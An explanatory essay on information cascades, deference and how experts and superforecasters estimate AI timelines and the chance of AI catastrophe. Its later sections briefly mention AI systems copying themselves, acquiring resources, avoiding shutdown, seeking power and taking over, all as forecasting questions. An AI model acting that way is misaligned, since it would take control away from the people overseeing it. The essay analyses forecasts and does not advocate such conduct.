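A group can reach the wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons well. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people choose between two answers in turn. Each has some private evidence and can see what everyone before them chose, but not why.

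Suppose each person's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, and people follow their own evidence when they are undecided.

1. The first person has nothing else to go on and follows her evidence.
2. The second sees her choice. If his evidence agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, so he is undecided and follows his own.
3. If the first two chose the same answer, the third knows that both had evidence for it. Even if her own evidence points the other way, it is two against one, so she joins them.
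4. The fourth knows that the third would have joined whatever her evidence was, and learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

If the first two people agree, the evidence held by the third person and everyone after them doesn't affect what anyone does. This is called an information cascade. If the first two disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again.

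The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Otherwise they split. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 16%

The same people would do much better if each wrote down an answer without seeing the others' and the majority decided:

| Number of people | Majority of independent votes is wrong | Last person in the sequence is wrong |
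|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 16% | 18% |
| 11 | 8% | 16% |
| 21 | 3% | 16% |
| 101 | less than 0.01% | 16% |

Once a cascade has started, the people who join it add no evidence. However many agree, their answer is still only about 84% likely to be right, based on the two matching pieces of evidence that started the cascade. Someone whose private evidence is right 90% of the time should therefore follow it even against a crowd of a million, if she knows that the crowd is a cascade. Because the crowd has so little evidence, a modest amount of new public information can also make everyone in it switch at once.

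Real discussions of AI timelines differ from the model in two ways that should help. First, people usually state a date or a probability instead of choosing between two answers. If the second person says 60%, but would have said 85% had his evidence agreed with the first person's, listeners can infer that his evidence pointed the other way, so they can still use it. Second, people give reasons. If everyone in the model had described their evidence along with their choice, the group would have done at least as well as the independent voters.

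Tyre and Benson-Tilsen were in effect disagreeing about whether listeners check the reasons they hear. Tyre thinks most do, in which case each check can add something new. If listeners mainly take in the conclusion, the group is closer to a cascade. Even honest checks add less than they seem to when a hundred people examine the same argument and most would miss the same flaw.

The model probably fits what people do better than what they say. Others can see that someone has left a job to work on AI safety, or that a foundation has turned down a proposal with a 30-year horizon, but they can't see how unsure that person or foundation was.

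AI then progressed faster than nearly all the forecasts. This is evidence in favour of whoever started the belief in short timelines, but it is little evidence about the reasoning of those who adopted it, though some of them may feel vindicated. A person who checked the argument and a person who copied the date made the same forecast and will get the same Brier score. In the model, 84% of cascades are right, even though almost everyone in them contributed no information. A reader choosing whom to trust about the next ten years needs to know who would have noticed if the argument had been bad, and the fast progress of 2025 and 2026 can't show that.

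### When talking helps a group and when it hurts

Experiments on real groups have given conflicting results. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in a year. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some students saw the other answers in their group of 12, some saw the average of those answers, and some saw nothing.

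The students who saw other answers became more confident and their estimates became more similar, but the groups' collective estimates didn't become reliably more accurate. As the range of answers narrowed, the true value tended to end up near the edge of the range or outside it, so someone who consulted the group afterwards would have found close agreement around a wrong number.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found a more encouraging result in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (2017). They put more than a thousand people into online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate things like the calories in a photographed meal. In some groups, everyone had the same number of neighbours and saw their average answer. These groups' averages moved towards the truth, because people whose first answers were good tended to change them less and so influenced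 the others more. In other groups, one person was connected to everybody. Those groups moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only when the estimate and the truth were on the same side of the group's average.

A small example shows both effects. Three people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. They say 100, 140 and 180, an average of 140. Suppose the first person is sure and keeps the same guess, while each of the others moves halfway towards the average of the other two people's guesses. The guesses become 100, 140 and 150, and the average improves to 130. If the first two people instead move halfway towards the third person's guess, because everybody listens to him, the guesses become 140, 160 and 180, and the average worsens to 160.

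Influence therefore helps when it is spread widely and when the people who hold firm are the accurate ones. This doesn't fully explain why the Zurich groups failed to improve, since they had no central person. There were only a dozen groups, all of them small, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

Neither condition clearly holds for AI timelines. A few sources have great influence, including METR's graph, the AI 2027 scenario and a handful of individual forecasters. If those sources are accurate, their influence makes other people more accurate too, and Kokotajlo's record so far is better than most. But their errors also spread. Someone who has counted a lot of sweets may know that her guess is good, but forecasters get no such feedback on when human-level AI will arrive, so the stubborn ones could just as well be hedgehogs.

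Lone dissenters have the same problem. Benson-Tilsen compares his situation to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which actors insisted that a short line was as long as a longer one and many participants went along with them. In his version, people on the street and at home all agree with the actors too. But Asch's participants could see which line was longer, while Benson-Tilsen had no such direct check on the claim he disputed, that current models have the tools to produce new ideas. After the mathematical results of 2026, that claim looks much more plausible than it did when he wrote.

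### Deferring without losing one's own view

Although Benson-Tilsen distrusts the consensus on timelines, he argues in *The problem of graceful deference* that anyone can become an expert on a few questions but has to defer on most of the ones they care about. His *Tools for deferring gracefully* suggests choosing one question to start studying each month or year and deferring on the rest for now, while watching for cascades, errors that everyone shares, and the false impression that a question is settled.

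*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* likewise calls it reasonable to defer on AI risk before you have studied the arguments. Choosing whom to follow is difficult. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a 2026 post, points out that the experts disagree, but also that the less you know about a subject, the less able you are to judge your own reasoning about it. It argues that reasoning purely from first principles often does worse than deference.

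Someone with little time can at least check where a consensus came from. Suppose ten acquaintances all expect human-level AI by about 2030. Six of them read AI 2027, three saw METR's graph, and one works on building AI systems. AI 2027's timelines model also used METR's data, so the ten opinions may come from only two or three separate sources.

There is a formula for this. If every pair of forecasters has errors with a correlation of ρ, then the average of n equally good forecasts is as accurate as the average of

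n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two. With ρ = 0.1, ten are worth 5.3. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI timelines, but a second opinion from someone who reads different things is probably worth more than twenty from the same circle.

How a community formed also matters. If people join because they already expect AI soon, their agreement is a result of who joined. *Ingroup deference* suggests that someone who learns that a community's beliefs were unusual from the start should move towards the views of people outside it. A reader objected that a community might have a good record on the very questions where its beliefs were unusual, and the early believers now have some claim to such a record on AI progress. The adjustment makes most sense when the community has no such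 record.

People who defer can also avoid making the problem worse for others by separately reporting what they would think on their own evidence and reasoning. A comment on Tyre's *Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs* (2022) calls this an "independent impression" and distinguishes it from an "all-things-considered belief", which also takes account of what other people think. If everyone reports only all-things-considered beliefs, listeners count the same evidence more than once.

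For example, Ana's own impression is that human-level AI is 20 years away, and Ben's is that it is 10. After Ana tells Ben her estimate, he gives it the same weight as his own and starts saying 15. Carla asks them both, hears 20 and 15, and settles on 17.5. If Ben had told her his own impression, she would have said 15. Ana's evidence now counts three times as much as Ben's in Carla's estimate, and Carla can't tell. Anyone who averages all three answers will also get 17.5, and will think it is based on three separate opinions.

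Ben was right to use 15 for his own decisions, since Ana may know something he doesn't. He only needed to tell Carla both numbers. The commenter on *Broad timelines* similarly gives probabilities close to what he thought before deferring to anyone, to avoid contributing to a cascade. People can do this even when their own impression is vague. Someone who has no impression can say so, and then the listener knows to ask whoever the date came from.

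Tyre adds in his post that people should feel free to hold beliefs they can't fully justify and act on them in their own lives, but that anyone who wants to influence what others do should give them reasons. By that standard, someone may turn down a pension because of a hunch about AI, but a funder who rejects a proposal because "timelines are short" should be able to say how short, how likely that is, and who made the estimate.

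## The risk of AI catastrophe, where no outcome can be checked

People who copy a date for human-level AI will eventually find out how far off it was, but nobody may ever find out whether an estimate of the chance that AI will destroy humanity was right. Suppose one forecaster puts that chance at 20% by 2100 and another at 0.12%. If AI does destroy humanity by then, nobody will be left to score them. If it doesn't, the first will have given that outcome 80% and the second 99.88%. The result would favour the second by only 99.88 / 80, or about 1.25 to 1, which is about as informative as a stranger's verdict in the lie-detection experiments.

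In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe existential risk as having slow feedback and "elusive proxies", meaning that few things we can observe soon are good substitutes for the outcome.

### Four months of argument

The 2022 tournament, whose short-range questions have partly resolved, also asked about the rest of the century. Most of these median forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*:

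| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Humanity goes extinct, from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the risk from AI and least about the risk from nuclear war. But people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics, so their answers about AI seem to reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, as well as what they knew about AI.

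Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, even though the participants argued for four months and could earn money by persuading others. The researchers think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. The first of these findings can be explained without bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable should expect the next two years to be fairly normal.

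Some participants blamed the format. They debated in written comments, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the details. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual sample, since 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI.

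The forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the risks are low, because someone who holds a common opinion and assumes others share it will predict their answers well whether or not the opinion is true.

### Whether a good record helps

After 38 short-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. We would have some reason to follow the most accurate forecasters if they had agreed about the long-range risks, but the results don't show such agreement.

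This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-range risk. Luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions, which makes real relationships harder to detect. Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, and the correlation between skill and giving lower risk estimates is 0.3. The correlation with the measured scores would then be only 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, and a study with 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. Also, few of the questions were about AI.

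The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters on the AI questions, and they were also more worried about AI. A reader of the tournament results pointed out that some forecasters with excellent recent records, including the Metaculus crowd and a group called Samotsvety, were also more worried than the typical superforecaster. He admitted that these were just a few cases he had happened to notice.

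### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a much smaller group. Its study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The institute reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts in the field, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

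Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The sceptics had little influence even on the worried group's small shift. Three of the six who lowered their estimates said they had done so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

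The participants also looked for cruxes among events that might happen by 2030. For each candidate, they estimated how likely it was and what they would think of the long-range risk if it did or didn't happen. For example, a worried participant might currently give a 25% chance of catastrophe, but would say 6.2% if a certain event happened and 29.7% if it did not. If the event has a 20% chance of happening, these figures fit together:

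0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Your current estimate of the risk should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. If you expect future evidence to make you less worried on average, you should already be less worried. You can, however, expect that evidence to change the mind of someone who disagrees with you.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Ezra Karger said that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose a worried participant gives the finding a 50% chance, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 26% if it happened and 14% if it didn't. If it doesn't happen, the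 two sides end up about six percentage points closer. If it does, they end up about five points further apart, although both are more worried than before. The sceptic is almost sure that it won't happen, so they expect the worried participant to move towards their view.

In the real study, the institute calculated that this crux would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, about 5%. Commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term effect on the economy, were not strong cruxes.

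Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap. Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, meaning AI that is better than people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

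For the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were alarmingly high. One said that governments should respond to a 1% risk of catastrophe as they would to a 25% risk. That may be true of precautions that are easy to take, but a government that would halt AI development at a 25% risk might well not do so at 0.12%.

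The institute concluded that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are kinds of base rate, and neither group could show that its own was the right one to use. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

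Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people would assume that someone they trust had changed their mind in response to surprising news. Relying on peers in this way could prolong the gap between the groups if everyone in a group waits for someone else to change their mind first.

### Estimates from 2026

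In May and June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports these medians:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

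The experts therefore thought rapid progress would make such a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. AI has mostly progressed faster than forecasters expected, so an expert who now thought rapid progress more likely, but kept these two estimates, should have become more worried overall.

People who work on the problem full time give higher figures. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people who attended a 2026 meeting on existential risk gave a median chance of 25% for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" by 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People seldom spend their careers on a danger they think is negligible, and one critic said the organisers had partly chosen guests who shared their outlook.

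The wording of that question matters too. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power. In the discussion below the survey, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave AI about a 35% chance of taking over within ten years. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so he could report a risk of 35% or 9%, depending on whether the question asked about takeover or extinction.

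Experts and superforecasters now agree more closely about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In the panel's spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

### Very small probabilities

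Sceptics' estimates are often well below 1%, and people are bad at putting numbers on events that unlikely. During the tournament, the institute also asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% among those who answered in percentages, and about a million times lower among others who saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000".

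The institute had changed two things at once, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from using odds and how much from the examples. One reader suggested separating the two effects by giving some people percentages with rare examples, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and others odds with common examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

The format probably explains some of the difference. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find a risk of "1 in 20" more alarming than one of "5%". Someone who feels that extinction is possible but very unlikely might accept "0.1%" but find the equivalent "1 in 1,000" too high and write "1 in a million" instead, expressing the same feeling with a number a thousand times smaller.

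An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, most of whom had considered the question before, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could matter. If changing the format lowered the AI experts' median by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

Researchers have also found errors in a consistent direction. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* notes that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, and that averaging forecasts doesn't always remove these errors. Suppose the right answer is 1 in 10,000. If nine forecasters give that answer and one says 5%, their average is about 0.5%, or 50 times too high. No forecaster could err as far in the other direction, because probabilities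 can't go below zero. The median would be right in this case, but not if most of the group had rounded up to 1%.

People can also err in the other direction. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, the institute explains that people often ignore a very unlikely event until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. So a survey may lead a forecaster to give too high a figure, while the same person acts in daily life as if the risk were zero.

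Ordinary scoring can't easily correct these errors. Even if a forecaster correctly gave each of 1,000 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance, there would still be a 37% chance that none of them happened. Karger says researchers don't yet know how to get good forecasts of such small probabilities.

### Multiplying the steps

Some people try to avoid guessing the whole risk by breaking it into steps. Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

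| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans strategically and has powerful abilities | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in very harmful ways | 65% |
| Humanity permanently loses nearly all its power as a result | 40% |
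| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Critics worry that a long list of steps makes the final estimate too low, a problem Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". If Carlsmith had set each of his six probabilities 10% below its correct value, their product would be 53% of what it should be (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). People are especially likely to set the later probabilities too low, because they have to imagine that all the earlier steps really happened and ask what else would then be true.

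For example, suppose a catastrophe needs four steps, and AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each step has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 30% chance. Before we know which, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying four of those gives 13%. But the steps tend to happen together. The right answer is

0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3⁴ = 33%

Carlsmith knew this, so he asked for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. It is unclear whether anybody can imagine that the earlier steps have already happened. In 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

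The same method can also push an estimate up. Someone could list six things that all have to go well for humanity to survive, give each an 80% chance, and conclude that the risk of catastrophe is 1 − 0.8⁶ = 74%. Writing out the steps to disaster and the steps to safety separately is therefore a useful check. If the two calculations give 5% and 74%, at least one is wrong, even if nobody can yet say which.

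### Experts who never see an answer

Moral philosophers have faced this problem for much longer. They often test theories against their judgements of imagined cases. In one such case, a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy patient and use her organs to save five others. Most people judge that this would be wrong, which counts against the theory that we should always do whatever produces the most well-being. But nothing that happens later will show whether the judgement was correct.

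The philosopher Robert Cummins argued in 1998 that philosophers' intuitions are worthless as evidence because nobody can calibrate them. A sailor can test a new telescope by looking at a distant ship and comparing the view with the ship itself once it comes in, but philosophers can't test their intuitions this way because they have no other way to find out what is right.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies to Cummins's demand that we trust a source only after checking it against another. First, that other source would need checking too, and so on without end, so nobody could trust even their eyesight. Second, the demand itself seems to rest on an intuition about what makes a belief justified, which is the kind of evidence Cummins rejects.

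These replies may defend intuition as a basic source of knowledge, but they do little to support estimates of AI risk. According to the encyclopedia, the demand is plausible for scientific instruments, and a forecaster's "20%" is more like an instrument reading than eyesight. We could check it against events if enough had occurred.

Defenders of philosophical expertise also argue that training makes philosophers' judgements better than other people's. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested part of this claim without needing to know the right answers. If someone's verdict on a case depends on which case they read first, at least one of the verdicts they could have given is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore gave moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. For example, some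 cases involved saving five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one person, and others involved saving them by pushing one person into its path. Order changed the philosophers' answers about as much as other people's. It also changed which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards.

Their second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), added a problem in which saving 200 of 600 people could also be described as letting 400 die. Philosophers were again swayed as easily as other academics, both by the order of the problems and by their wording. Making them wait and consider other ways of describing the case did not help. Those who said they were experts on these issues, or already had a stable opinion, did no better.

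This is strong evidence against philosophers' expertise on these cases, but it may not extend to all their judgements. The encyclopedia cites a 2021 review by Joshua Knobe, who found that people's philosophical intuitions were surprisingly stable across cultures, education levels and question order. Judgements about trolley cases may be unusually easy to sway. A stable judgement could also be consistently wrong.

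In *Skill and Scepticism*, Greve (2018) defends a more modest kind of expertise, which he calls "sceptical skill". Experts may have the same misleading impressions as everybody else, but know when not to trust them. His example is a picture in which parallel lines seem to slope. A careful viewer still sees them slope, but compares each line with the next and concludes that they are parallel. A forecaster could similarly distrust the first tiny probability that comes to mind and ask the question again in another form. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results suggest that being told to reflect isn't enough, but the careful viewer also had a method for checking the lines.

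### Checks that don't need the outcome

Forecasters of AI risk can also check whether their answers are consistent with each other. The sceptics in the 22-person study put the chance of serious harm from AI within a thousand years at 30%. Spread evenly, that risk would be 1 − 0.7^0.077, or about 2.7%, over the 77 years to 2100. That is more than 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The two answers can still be consistent, because the thousand-year question covered much milder disasters and the sceptics expected AI to take control centuries later. But a sceptic should be able to say how much of the difference each reason explains.

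The 2026 panel passed a similar test, since its estimates imply about the same non-AI risk whether AI progress is rapid or slow. For rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves about 5% for other causes. For slow progress, the panel put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 2%, and the typical expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI. The total should therefore be nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes.

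A person can check whether their estimate is stable by writing it down as a percentage and then, some weeks later, as odds. If they give 1% the first time and 1 in 100,000 the second, they don't have a precise opinion and should report the whole range. Stable and coherent estimates can still be wrong, since someone who answers "zero" to every question would pass both tests.

Forecasts about smaller harms will be easier to score. The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying these figures puts the chance of such an event by 2031 at about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. If several have happened by then, both groups probably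 underestimated the risk of accidents and misuse, but this would be weaker evidence about whether AI could wipe out humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a separate survey of 272 experts that also asked about harms within five years.

Forecasters can also be scored on one part of the long-range risk while the rest remains unknown. At its simplest, the calculation is:

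chance of AI catastrophe = chance of powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, but correcting that mistake would barely raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe in the 22-person study. The sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100, and raising that to 100% while changing nothing else would move their estimate only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their estimate would change far more if they expected people to stay in control for a few years after powerful AI arrives instead of a few centuries, and no benchmark has yet tested how long people would stay in control.
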